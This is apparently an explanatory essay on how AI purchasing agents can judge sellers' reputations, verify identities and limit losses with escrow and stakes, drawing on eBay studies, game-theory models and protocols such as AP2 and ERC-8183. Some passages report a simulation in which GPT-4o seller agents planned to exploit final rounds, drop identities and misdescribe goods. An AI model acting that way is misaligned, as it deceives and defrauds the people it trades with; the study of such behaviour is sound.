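The students' earnings show how well a seller's history predicted shipping. A buyer got 50 cents if the item came, nothing if it didn't, and 35 cents for not buying. In the feedback market, buyers earned an average of 40 cents when they ordered from a seller who had shipped its previous order, 31 cents from a seller with no history, and 17 cents from one who had failed to ship last time. These averages imply that the three groups shipped about 80%, 62% and 34% of the time, so only the first group was above the 70% threshold at which ordering earns as much as not buying.

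The student buyers ordered from 65% of the sellers who had shipped last time and 33% of those who hadn't. An agent that applied the threshold would have trusted the first group more often than they did and the second group less often. This is probably the clearest human evidence that an agent with an informative record shouldn't just copy people's average level of trust.

Such an agent would also never try a newcomer. A buyer who takes a chance on an unknown seller in the feedback market produces information that mostly helps other people, while a buyer with a fixed partner keeps the benefit. Bolton and colleagues argue that this is part of why fixed partners did better. If every purchasing agent waits for another to go first, honest newcomers can't get started, so a marketplace may have to pay for their first few trials.

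Buyers who had lost money on their last order were also less willing to trust the next seller, even when that seller's record was good. Bolton and colleagues suggest offsetting this by publishing the delivery rate for the whole market. An agent could use that rate as its starting estimate of *π* and treat its own bad experience as one more observation among thousands.

The experiment suggests that reputation records both reveal character and create incentives. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds of both the feedback and partners markets, so most sellers seem to have shipped earlier to protect their future business. But a seller's last decision also predicted the next one. That shouldn't happen in the standard models of a game with a known end, where dishonest sellers imitate honest ones in the early rounds, but some of the students apparently didn't do this. The computer reported every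 shipping decision automatically and truthfully, so a real marketplace would probably do worse.

### What buyers paid for a good name

Resnick and colleagues ran their test on eBay with a postcard dealer who had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He sold closely matched pairs of lots, one under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities. The lots in each pair were assigned at random, and the service was the same. Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.23 at the median price of $14.99.

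This is better evidence than a simple comparison of sellers, because experienced sellers may also write better listings and stock better goods. The estimated premium is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to almost 19%. Some of the premium may also have come from people who already knew the dealer, since his earlier customers made up a larger share of bidders on his own lots than on the new sellers' lots.

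A premium of this size would be a weak bond on its own. Suppose a seller could cheat on the $100 job, drop its name and carry on as a newcomer at a price about $8 lower. It would then lose $8 a job rather than its whole $30 profit. At a discount factor of 0.9 that adds up to about $73, barely more than the $70 it saves by cheating, and the new name would soon start to earn a premium of its own. (The dealer also sold 63% of his lots under his own name and 56% under the new ones, so a newcomer may lose some sales as well.)

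In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought from three of the new sellers so they could leave each one or two negative ratings, then compared them with new sellers who had no negative ratings over 35 more pairs. The sellers with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, with no significant difference in price. Thirty-five pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the negative ratings were vague and came from accounts with no history. But Resnick and colleagues think the main reason for the similar results is that most buyers never clicked through to the details, and the net scores shown on the listings were almost the same.

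A single bad rating is much more informative in a short record than in a long one. On one day's eBay sales in 1999, sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings and no neutral or negative ones received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers who already had exactly one such rating. For sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, one earlier neutral or negative rating made no detectable difference. An agent can read an entire record with almost no effort, which may be its biggest advantage over a human shopper.

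Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5% to minus 8% after a seller's first negative rating. Further negative ratings had much less effect but arrived 25% faster than the first. Perhaps sellers try less hard once their record is spoiled, or perhaps buyers feel freer to complain about a seller others have already criticised. The study was observational, so whatever led to the first negative rating may also have reduced sales.

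### Sellers who are about to leave

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have cheated buyers because they no longer needed a good reputation, while others may have had failing businesses that couldn't fill their orders. In either case, a buyer who has paid in advance loses its money.

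A lifetime average hides this kind of decline. If a seller completes 980 jobs without a fault and then fails on four of the next 20, its overall success rate is still 99.6%, although its rate over the last 20 jobs is 80%. An agent should compare the two rates before it pays, and give a sudden drop more weight than its share of the total.

AI sellers seem to notice the same opportunity. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of buyers and sellers that all ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Sellers could pass off poor goods as good ones, and in one version of the market buyers' ratings were the only check on them. When Lei and colleagues probed the sellers' plans, all the sellers intended to exploit the final rounds, and about 63% showed an intention to drop their identity and come back under a new one.

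A model may not carry out the plans it describes, though, and asking about a weakness may prompt it to consider exploiting it. In an average run, only about 46 of the 357 transactions (13%) involved misdescribed goods. The simulation also made honesty less profitable, since a seller earned $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one and $4 by honestly selling a good one. The result is decent evidence that a language model can recognize when its reputation is about to become worthless, but much weaker evidence about how often it will act on that.

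### How honest ratings mislead

A record can be badly wrong even if every rating in it is sincere. The simplest reason is that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, as Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings*. On eBay, part of the reason for this reluctance is that negative feedback takes more effort than no feedback, and at least one buyer who left some faced a lawsuit from the seller, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

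Buyers may also fear a bad rating in return. If both sides can rate each other, a buyer who complains risks its own reputation, and a polite buyer can hope for politeness in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2010) combines eBay data with laboratory experiments and finds that this reciprocity distorts ratings and reduces both trust and trade. The economist Saeedi reports that the overall quality of eBay's marketplace improved after the site acted against sellers who retaliated. An agent reading a two-sided record should find out whether either party could see the other's rating before giving its own, and discount the praise if so.

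Missing ratings also contain information about a seller. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis built a measure for eBay called "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all its transactions instead of only the rated ones. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) repeats their example of two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, seller A from 120 transactions and seller B from 150. Both are 99% positive on the usual measure, but A scores 82.5% on the new one and B scores 66%.

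The new measure can be read as a worst case in which every buyer who stayed silent was unhappy. If unhappy meant cheated, A would still clear the 67% threshold for the $100 job and B would just miss it. Both sellers' true records are probably much better than that, because many satisfied customers don't leave ratings either. But B has 50 unrated transactions and A has only 20, which is a reason to prefer A that doesn't show up in the ordinary score.

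Nosko and Tadelis argue that eBay had its own reasons to care about bad sellers, because buyers may judge the whole site by a single purchase and leave when good sellers would have kept them. They report benefits from a controlled experiment in which eBay gave better sellers priority. It probably helped that sellers couldn't see the measure, because a seller that knows unrated sales count against it has a reason to pester its customers for ratings. An outside buyer can do the same calculation only if the marketplace publishes the number of completed deals, so an agent should look for that number and be a little suspicious if it is missing.

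Missing feedback may become harder to interpret as more buyers are agents. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of eBay's buyers left feedback despite gaining nothing by it, which they attribute to courtesy. An agent instructed only to save its principal money would not leave feedback out of courtesy. The obvious remedy is for marketplaces to make agents report every outcome as part of settling the deal, which would make the marketplaces' records more like the automatic histories in the student experiment.

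Ratings also cluster near the top. The same earlier study found that eBay sellers received negative feedback only 1% of the time. If almost every seller has a high score, so do most of the bad ones, and the buyer is in the right-hand column of the earlier table or somewhere worse. The rare negative ratings then carry most of the information, and their comments may matter more than their number. A buyer of data cleaning should treat "arrived a day late" very differently from "never arrived".

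A short record can also make an unreliable seller look reliable. A seller who delivers only 60% of the time has a 22% chance of completing its first three jobs without a failure, but only a 0.6% chance of completing its first ten. Ten clean jobs are therefore good evidence against a careless seller, though not against one that is waiting to cheat on a bigger job.

The past jobs may also have been of a different kind from the new one. eBay added together the feedback that people received as buyers and as sellers, so someone could earn a respectable score by paying promptly for purchases and then start selling. Paying on time is weak evidence that someone will ship on time. The problem is likely to be worse for AI agents, because the models tested by Shi and colleagues varied sharply from one game to the next in how reliably they kept their word. A seller's agent that has completed a thousand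 good translations may also be honest and still deliver a bad dataset.

### What an agent should take from a record

An agent should ask for the list of past deals rather than rely on the score. For each deal, it needs the date, value, type of work and outcome, and whether the buyer left a rating. It can then look at the deals that resemble the one it is considering.

Suppose a seller advertises a rating of 99% and has completed 200 jobs. The buyer's agent narrows them down in steps.

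| Past jobs | Total | Positive | Negative | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 200 | 140 | 2 | 58 |
| Worth $50 or more | 40 | 27 | 2 | 11 |
| Also data cleaning | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Also in the last six months | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The impressive record has shrunk to eight recent jobs, which are too few to use on their own. The agent can combine them with what it knows about the market. If sellers there deliver on 80% of comparable jobs, the agent might count that as ten past jobs, eight of them good. Adding this seller's six rated jobs, five of them good, gives 13 good jobs out of 16, or 81%. Counting the two unrated jobs as failures gives 13 out of 18, or 72%.

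Both figures exceed the 67% threshold for the $100 job, so the agent can pay in advance, but they fall short of the 86% it would need before also handing over a sensitive password. The headline score of 99% would have met both thresholds.

The weight of ten jobs is a judgement, and it should be higher in a market where sellers are much alike and lower where they differ widely. Throwing out older or less similar jobs entirely is a bit crude, and an agent could instead count each one as a fraction of a job. But it shouldn't let 150 jobs worth a few dollars each outweigh the handful that were about as tempting to cheat on as this one. If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the agent can ask the seller about the unrated jobs or offer it a smaller piece of the work first.

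## Checking who stands behind an identity

A seller's record is much less useful to a buyer if the seller can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. This is called whitewashing, and a principal that runs software agents can do it in seconds. Before relying on a record, a buyer's agent should know how difficult or expensive it would be for the seller to get a new name, and who would be held responsible for a theft under the old one.

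### Why free names hurt newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large community whose members meet a random partner each round. If both partners cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see each name's history, but anyone can take a new name for free. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the members.

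If names were permanent, members could welcome newcomers, punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and cooperate fully. But when members can freely change names, a cheater comes back as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, but that threat is as fragile as contagion, and one malicious member could end cooperation for everyone.

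A more robust rule requires newcomers to cooperate with established members, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. If members stay for ten rounds on average, established members need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make starting again under a new identity unattractive. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where 1/α is the average number of rounds a member stays. The loss is about 5% when the average stay is ten rounds and 14% when it is four.

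Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one that always punishes newcomers. Established members have to do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to become a newcomer again. Punishing newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated would make little difference, because in a large community someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

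It can be rational to distrust newcomers even if nearly all of them are honest. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a girl who said she was 15 spent months deceiving an online group for parents of premature babies. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

### What a new name must cost

In the $100 job, a seller that cheats saves $70 of work. If it can return at once under a new name, it loses no later business, so only the cost of the new name can deter it. The seller pays that cost in the next round, so at a discount factor of 0.9 it counts for 10% less today. To deter cheating, a new name must therefore cost about $78 ($70 divided by 0.9).

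If re-entry is free, buyers can instead refuse to hire any newcomer for their first three rounds. Like the three-job boycott, this is just enough to deter cheating. But buyers can't tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so honest newcomers have to wait too. Each job an honest newcomer misses wastes $80 of joint gain, or $240 over three rounds.

A seller can also easily get around a waiting period by registering five spare names today and letting them age while it trades under a sixth. The buyer should count the rounds in which the seller did real work under a name and ignore the name's registration date.

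Having newcomers charge less is less wasteful. If a new seller charges about $22 for its first job and $100 afterwards, a cheat gives up $78 each time it changes its name. The work still gets done, and the discount goes to a buyer instead of being lost. A buyer who risks $22 for work worth $150 also needs only a 15% chance of delivery to break even. Friedman and Resnick similarly find that transfers from newcomers to established members waste less than a slow start at low stakes.

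Real markets may not produce a discount of this size by themselves. When the postcard dealer sold under new names on eBay, his prices were only about 8% lower.

### Fees and names that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick consider charging everyone an entry fee. The fee need not be wasteful, because the community can share the money among its members, and an honest member would get its fee back on average. However, members might then stay just to collect their share, and those who stayed only briefly would lose money.

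If the community keeps the money, the fee drives some honest people away. A student who wants to clean two datasets would pay $78 to join and earn only $60. The same fee would do little to deter a seller with ten prepaid orders, who could save $700 by doing none of them. Friedman and Resnick conclude more generally that the best single fee will often exclude some honest members and still be too low to deter the richest cheats.

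They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where an intermediary gives each person at most one permanent name for a particular community. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust them, so in equilibrium everybody would choose the permanent kind. Members could then trust newcomers from the start, because a cheat couldn't get a second permanent name.

A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a name without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. A member writes a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with her real signature. The intermediary checks that she hasn't had a name before and signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She now has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen.

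For AI agents, the intermediary should issue one name per principal rather than one per agent, because a principal can create as many agents as it likes. A cheat would probably find it harder to set up a second company than to get a second username, though a determined one might still manage it, or borrow other people's identities. The scheme also depends on the intermediary being honest and keeping its signing key safe.

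### When a good name makes theft more tempting

In Friedman and Resnick's model, every encounter is worth the same amount. In most markets, though, a good reputation brings a seller more business, and so more money to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study what happens when a seller can steal that money and then start again.

In the model, a reputation has a level, meaning how good the ratings are, and a depth, meaning how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine *v*, the value of the business that customers entrust to the seller each round. A high level attracts more business when the record behind it is deep.

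The seller may also have to post a stake, a deposit that it forfeits if it is found to have cheated. Let *f* be the seller's fee as a share of *v*, *k* the stake as a share of *v*, and *a* the cost of tying up each dollar of stake for a round. An honest seller then earns

*fv* − *akv*,

minus whatever it spends on quality. A seller that cheats takes a share *θ* of the business, loses its stake and pays a cost *R* to re-enter the market, which leaves it with

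(*θ* − *k*)*v* − *R*.

It then carries on with a damaged reputation or a new name. If quality costs nothing extra, cheating pays better than honesty in the current round whenever

*k* < (*θ* − *f* − *R*/*v*) / (1 − *a*).

Gatta and colleagues call the right-hand side, calculated for a seller with a perfect reputation, the myopic staking threshold. It is myopic because it leaves out everything after the current round.

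The $100 job fits this formula if the seller can steal the whole payment, its $30 profit counts as a 30% fee and a new name is free. With a 5% cost of capital, the threshold stake is 0.70/0.95, or about 74% of the business. A seller that stakes $74 would gain $26 by cheating and about $26.30 by being honest. The cost of capital makes little difference here, since the threshold would still be 70% without it.

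The size of the order matters more, because the cost of a new name is fixed. If re-entering under a new name costs $78, a seller handling $100 a round needs no stake, but one handling $1,000 a round would need a stake of about 65%.

A patient seller also cares about later rounds, so a better reputation increases both the future fees it would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal today. Gatta and colleagues show that when each job changes the reputation only slightly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. This condition means that an extra dollar of business adds more to the possible theft than to the present value of all future fees.

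For the $100 job at δ = 0.9, an extra dollar of business every round adds $3 to the seller's future profit from honesty and $1 to what it could steal, so a better reputation strengthens its reason to be honest. The two amounts are equal at δ = 0.7, as in the original calculation for repeat business.

An agent that handles other people's money for a small commission is more worrying. In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues assume that the agent charges a 6% fee and can steal 70% of the money it handles. At δ = 0.9, each extra dollar of business is then worth 60 cents in future fees and 70 cents in theft. A better reputation brings such an agent more business, and so makes it more tempted to cheat. A purchasing agent should therefore be wary of trusting a broker with a large sum because of an excellent score, especially if the broker earns little on the transaction.

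Gatta and colleagues also solved the full problem on a computer and counted the share of possible reputations at which cheating was the better choice. Higher stakes and more patient sellers generally reduced this share. In one set of runs where reputations changed very slowly, the share eventually fell to zero as they raised the stake from zero to 30% of business. Their simple formulas were accurate when each round changed the reputation by 0.1%, but became less reliable as that rate rose towards 20%.

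In the model, forcing a cheat to start again under a new name generally deterred cheating better than letting it keep trading with a bad mark on its record. A new name starts with a level and depth of 0.01, which brings in 1% of the maximum business, whereas a cheat that keeps its old name also keeps most of its record. A marketplace should therefore close a cheat's account, as long as new accounts start near the bottom, because a forced restart would be a much weaker punishment if buyers welcomed newcomers.

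Gatta and colleagues find that a higher stake never increases the effort that sellers who stay honest put into quality, and can reduce it, because the cost of capital makes extra business less valuable to them.

All of this is theoretical and uses no data from a real agent market. The model replaces individual ratings with their average effect, so a seller can't be unlucky, and it leaves out fake ratings and owners who run many identities at once. It also assumes that cheating always damages the seller's reputation or forces a restart. The 74% figure is a useful guide to how much a seller with a new name and nothing else behind it needs to put at risk, but it isn't a universal deposit rate.

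### Four meanings of "verified"

A marketplace might call a seller's agent "verified" for several quite different reasons.

| What the buyer wants to know | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which key signed this message? | A digital signature | Who holds the key, and how many other keys they have |
| Which software is running? | A signed report from the computer's hardware | Whether the software is honest or any good |
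| Who authorised the agent to do this? | A signed permission from the principal | Whether the principal is honest or has any money |
| Who will pay if the agent cheats? | A named person or firm that accepts liability, or a deposit | Whether the buyer can actually collect |

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. This check provides excellent evidence that the same key was used to sign last month's contract and today's, but a cheat can generate a new pair of keys for free.

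ERC-8004, a standard on the Ethereum blockchain, has open registries for agents' identities, feedback and checks of their work. Gatta and colleagues explain that its identity registry gives each agent a lasting entry showing which blockchain address controls it. They call this a protocol identity, and point out that the standard provides no economic identity, meaning a link to someone who can be held to account. An entry is therefore weak evidence that a real business is behind the agent.

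The standard's validation registry can hold evidence about software, including cryptographic proofs and reports backed by hardware. A buyer could use this evidence to check whether the program that earned a good record is still the one doing the work, but not whether its owner has instructed it to cheat, unless the hardware check also covered those instructions.

An agent with a genuine signature and the right software version may still lack permission to make a particular deal. If a data-cleaning firm authorises its agent to accept jobs worth up to $100 and the agent accepts one for $5,000, the firm may refuse to honour the deal.

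For the $100 job, the buyer should care most about who will pay if the agent fails. If a solvent firm has clearly agreed to refund any job its agent doesn't finish, the buyer can largely ignore which model the agent runs on. Knowing everything about the agent's key, software and permissions doesn't give the buyer the same protection, because the company behind the agent could still have no assets.

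### One signed purchase, from consent to checkout

Most recent work on signed agent purchases deals with permission. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's central document is the mandate, a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, from AP2, covers both purchases the user approves on the spot and purchases an agent completes alone.

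Suppose the buyer in the $100 job wants its agent to hire a data cleaner overnight. The purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits without naming a final deal. One describes the work and lists acceptable sellers. The other caps the payment at $100. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as is practical.
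2. A trusted screen shows the limits to the user, who confirms them with a fingerprint or something similar, and the screen signs the mandates. No language model is allowed to run this screen.
3. The user goes to bed. The agent agrees on a job with a seller, and the seller signs the final terms and price.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this exact deal and signs them with its own key. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the seller's signed terms, so nobody can quietly swap the terms later.
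5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The seller receives the token and the mandates for the job. It checks the signatures, confirms that the fingerprint matches the terms it signed, and tests the deal against each limit that applies. If anything fails, it must refuse and return an error.
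7. The seller's payment processor checks that the token is meant for this purchase, takes the payment and sends out a signed receipt. The seller signs a receipt for the order as well.

AP2 treats an agent driven by a language model as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to perform every check. An agent tricked into trying to spend $500 would fail at step 5, however convincing its explanation. The agent also must not present the same open mandates for a second deal unless it has received a rejection for the first.

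AP2 also lets the company that supplies the agent sign on the user's behalf. The seller then relies on that company's word that the user agreed. The company becomes a trust anchor, a party whose statements the rest of the system accepts without further proof.

Card networks have their own schemes, including Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay. Visa's is meant to help shops tell real shopping agents from malicious bots. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its request to the shop's website. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the agent's public key to check the signature against it.

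According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the request can show that the agent is trusted and means to browse or buy, that its user already has an account with the shop, and how the user will pay. The shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, so Visa is the trust anchor. The initial specifications cover only Visa's network, although Visa says it is working with other companies and standards bodies on compatibility.

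### Who checks the seller?

These schemes mainly help the seller trust the buyer's agent. In the $100 job, however, the buyer is at risk because the buyer pays first, and a purchase can pass every check in AP2 even when the seller is a thief.

AP2 requires sellers to sign the terms, and in the version for Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) checkouts, the buyer's signature also covers the seller's, as UCP's *AP2 Mandates* sets out. This gives the buyer good evidence of what the seller promised. The user can also restrict the agent to a list of sellers. But according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the record that identifies a seller contains only an ID, a name and an optional website. It doesn't show who owns the seller or whether the seller delivers.

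According to the same documentation, the user, the agent's developer, the seller or the payment companies could be accountable when a purchase goes wrong. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that would help payment networks decide who is, but its specification does not cover how disputes are handled.

A shop that accepts cards normally has an account with a bank or payment company that knows who it is, and a cheated customer can often dispute the charge. The buyer's agent is the new element in an ordinary online purchase, so it makes sense for the designers to start there. The gap is more serious when one agent hires another and pays in digital currency. AP2 has a sample purchase that uses x402, a protocol for paying this way over the web, but x402 doesn't automatically provide a bank that knows the seller or a right to dispute the charge.

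Proof that the buyer authorised the payment doesn't make the seller more likely to deliver, so the buyer's agent needs matching evidence from the seller. Before paying, it could ask for a statement signed by the seller's principal that names the principal, confirms that this agent may accept $100 jobs, and promises a refund if the work doesn't arrive. It should check the principal's key against a source the seller doesn't control, such as a marketplace that has confirmed the principal is a registered firm, because a cheat could otherwise invent the principal as easily as the agent.

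### What permanent names cost

An agent that cheats under a permanent name loses its future business. Permanent names also give buyers less reason to make honest newcomers wait or work for low pay.

The main drawback is a loss of privacy. Moore (2018), in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, separates durability, which is how hard it is to change an identity within one setting, from connectedness, which is how far others can link what someone does across settings. People tend to lump the two together, but Moore points out that a durable identity doesn't have to be a real name.

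For reputation to work, an identity has to last, but it usually doesn't have to link much of its owner's activity. Someone hiring a data-cleaning agent benefits from seeing its other data-cleaning jobs, but has no need to see its owner's medical purchases. A real name links the two. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* warns that a name now works as an index to a huge and permanent store of information about a person. Agents could make this worse, because they can search that store before every small purchase.

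Friedman and Resnick pointed out that someone has to decide how widely each permanent name applies. A name that covers every online auction builds a longer record and gives a seller more to lose by cheating, but it also forces someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys to use the same name for both. For purchasing agents, a separate name for each broad line of work seems a reasonable compromise. It also fits the evidence that an agent's honesty on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its honesty on another.

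Permanent names can exclude people as well. Some honest sellers have no documents that the issuer accepts, or live somewhere it doesn't operate. An issuer that controls entry to a large market may charge too much or favour its own partners. A seller that loses its only name through a mistake also needs some way to appeal. Buyers who refuse all unverified sellers will miss some good deals, so they can reduce the exclusion by trying these sellers on small jobs or paying them after delivery.

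The harder conflict is between privacy and compensation. In *Online Masquerade*, Véliz describes a similar tension over online speech, where people want no penalty for good speech and an appropriate one for harmful speech. A blind signature protects a seller's privacy so well that even the intermediary can't identify whom to sue. If the intermediary instead keeps a sealed record of who owns each name, it can reveal the owner after a court or arbitrator rules against them, but the seller has to trust it not to leak the record.

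For a $100 job, a lawsuit would probably cost more than it recovered, so a permanent pseudonym with a relevant record may be all the buyer needs. A sealed record is easier to justify when the seller also needs the password, which raises the buyer's possible loss to $300. If knowing the owner's identity let the buyer recover half its losses on average, the trust threshold for that job would fall from 86% to 75%, and a seller that is 81% likely to deliver would be worth hiring.

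## Using escrow, stakes and refunds to limit the loss

Escrow holds the buyer's payment until somebody decides that the seller has done the work, so a cheated buyer may not have to sue to get the money back. The buyer depends much less on the seller's honesty, but both sides depend on whoever makes that decision.

### One escrowed job, from deposit to payment

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft Ethereum standard for deals of this kind. A program on the blockchain holds the money, and an evaluator judges the work. The buyer names the evaluator when it creates the job.

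For the $100 job, the buyer posts a description of the work, an evaluator and a deadline. The two sides agree on the price, and the buyer pays $100 into the program. The seller cleans the dataset and submits a short reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. The evaluator then approves or rejects the work.

| State of the job | What can happen next | Where the $100 is |
|---|---|---|
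| Open | The buyer deposits the money or cancels | With the buyer |
| Funded | The seller submits work, the evaluator rejects the job, or the deadline passes | In escrow |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves or rejects the work, or the deadline passes | In escrow |
| Completed | Nothing | With the seller, minus any fee |
| Rejected or expired | Nothing | Back with the buyer |

Once the deadline passes, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the seller has submitted perfect work that the evaluator hasn't looked at yet. A seller that finishes an hour before the deadline may therefore go unpaid, so sellers should ask for a deadline well after the day they expect to finish.

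The draft requires the buyer to state the price it expects when it makes the deposit, and the deposit fails if the agreed price is different. Its sample code omits this check and lets only the seller set the price. A seller could then raise the price just before the deposit goes through, up to the amount the buyer has authorised the program to take. A buyer's agent using that code should authorise exactly $100.

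The buyer can also attach a "hook", an extra program that runs before and after most steps. A hook might refuse any seller whose reputation is too low. But a faulty or malicious hook can block the evaluator's approval until the deadline. The buyer then gets its money back, because no hook can block that refund. The seller should therefore check the hook as carefully as the price.

### Who decides that the work was done?

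ERC-8183 does not allow appeals. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject jobs arbitrarily, and they recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs. The choice of evaluator therefore matters at least as much as the program that holds the money.

The standard lets the buyer act as its own evaluator, which is quick and free but means the seller has to trust the buyer. The seller has to do $70 of work before it knows whether the buyer will approve it, and once the buyer has the dataset, it can reject the work and take back its $100. The seller stands to gain $30 or lose $70, so it should accept the job only if it thinks the buyer is at least 70% likely to pay. That is close to the 67% confidence the buyer needed in the seller when it paid in advance. This arrangement may still suit a seller whose customer is a large firm with a good record of paying.

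A program can also act as the evaluator. For the data-cleaning job, it could check that the file has no duplicate rows and that every date is in the right format. A program can't be bribed, but a seller could pass these tests by deleting every row that looked difficult. CryptoSlate lists staking and cryptographic proofs among the ways to back up an evaluator's verdict, but says none is yet a settled standard for commerce between agents.

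That leaves an independent person, firm or agent as the evaluator, which costs money and takes time. Under the current draft, the seller must wait for the evaluator before being paid, even if the buyer is satisfied. In the draft's discussion thread, *ERC-8183*, one participant asks why the buyer can't release the payment itself, since most deals don't end in a dispute. The question is reasonable, because a satisfied buyer gains nothing from the wait.

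### What escrow does for the buyer and the seller

Suppose the evaluator is independent and refunds a cheated buyer 95% of the time. A dispute costs the buyer $5, and an honest seller always gets paid. If the seller cheats, the buyer pays the $5 and has a 5% chance of losing its $100, so its expected loss is $10. The trust threshold falls from 67% to 10/60, or about 17%.

A seller that delivers nothing now has only a 5% chance of receiving the $100, so it can expect to make $5 by cheating, less than the $30 it would earn from honest work. Even a selfish seller that will never meet this buyer again now has a good reason to deliver.

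Both effects depend on the evaluator. If it refunded cheated buyers less than 70% of the time, the seller would make more by cheating than by doing the work.

Escrow also makes it less important to choose the right seller. In the earlier market where half the sellers would deliver, reading reputation records was worth an average of $17.50 for each seller the buyer looked up. With escrow, the buyer could hire sellers at random and still make $20 a job on average. If it also read the records and refused sellers with low scores, it would make $22 for each seller it looked up, so the records would add only $2.

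If a seller is likely to deliver anyway, escrow may not be worth its fee. It reduces the buyer's expected loss by $90 when the seller cheats and does nothing for the buyer otherwise. With a seller that is 90% likely to deliver, this protection is worth $9. With one that is 99% likely to deliver, it is worth 90 cents, so a buyer should not pay $2 for it.

A seller that can't clean data at all is harder to deter, because it could never have earned the $30 and so gives up nothing by trying for the $5. A fraudster could therefore submit junk to thousands of buyers and collect from the few whose evaluators make a mistake. Requiring each seller to deposit $6, and to forfeit it if the evaluator rejects the work, would make those attempts lose money on average.

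### Stakes when the buyer pays first

If a seller needs the money before it starts, perhaps to pay for computing time, the buyer can ask for a stake instead of holding back the payment. If cheating is always caught, a seller that takes the $100 and forfeits a stake of *k* dollars keeps 100 − *k*. Honest work earns $30, so the stake must be at least $70. It must be slightly higher if tying up the money costs the seller something, as in the staking model of Gatta and colleagues.

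A $70 stake deters the seller wherever the forfeited money goes, but it reduces the buyer's loss only if the buyer receives it.

| Arrangement | Buyer's expected loss if the seller cheats | Buyer's trust threshold | Seller's expected takings from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment first, no stake | $100 | 67% | $100 |
| Payment first, $70 stake that nobody receives | $100 | 67% | $30 |
| Payment first, $70 stake that goes to the buyer | $30 | 38% | $30 |
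| Payment first, $100 stake that goes to the buyer | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Escrow with a 95% refund rate and a $5 dispute cost | $10 | 17% | $5 |

The rows with stakes assume that catching a cheat is certain and costs the buyer nothing, which flatters them in comparison with escrow.

A $70 stake has the same weakness as escrow against a seller with no honest way to earn the $30, because that seller would still keep $30 after forfeiting the stake. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by Mehta and colleagues, uses a stricter rule. Cheating must lose money, so the stake must exceed the price minus whatever the cheat spends on its fake product. A seller that delivers nothing would have to stake more than $100. The higher stake makes sense for an unknown seller, but $70 is enough for a firm that clearly can do the work.

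### AI sellers with something to forfeit

A truth warrant is a stake attached to a single claim about a product. Lei and colleagues tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, their simulated market of GPT-4o agents. In each run, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, with five runs per condition. Buyers' ratings were the only check on sellers in some conditions, while in others sellers could also attach a warrant to a product. A buyer that received a poor product in place of a good one could challenge the claim for $1, and if the challenge succeeded, the seller forfeited $8 to the buyer.

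When a buyer successfully challenged a misdescribed product, the seller lost $8, which turned its $6 profit into a $2 loss. The buyer received the $8 and paid a $1 challenge fee, so it ended up $3 ahead instead of $4 down.

Lei and colleagues also tested sellers under financial pressure by sending them a message about rising platform fees, falling prices at competitors or an urgent loan payment. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average per run, first with ratings alone and then with warrants added.

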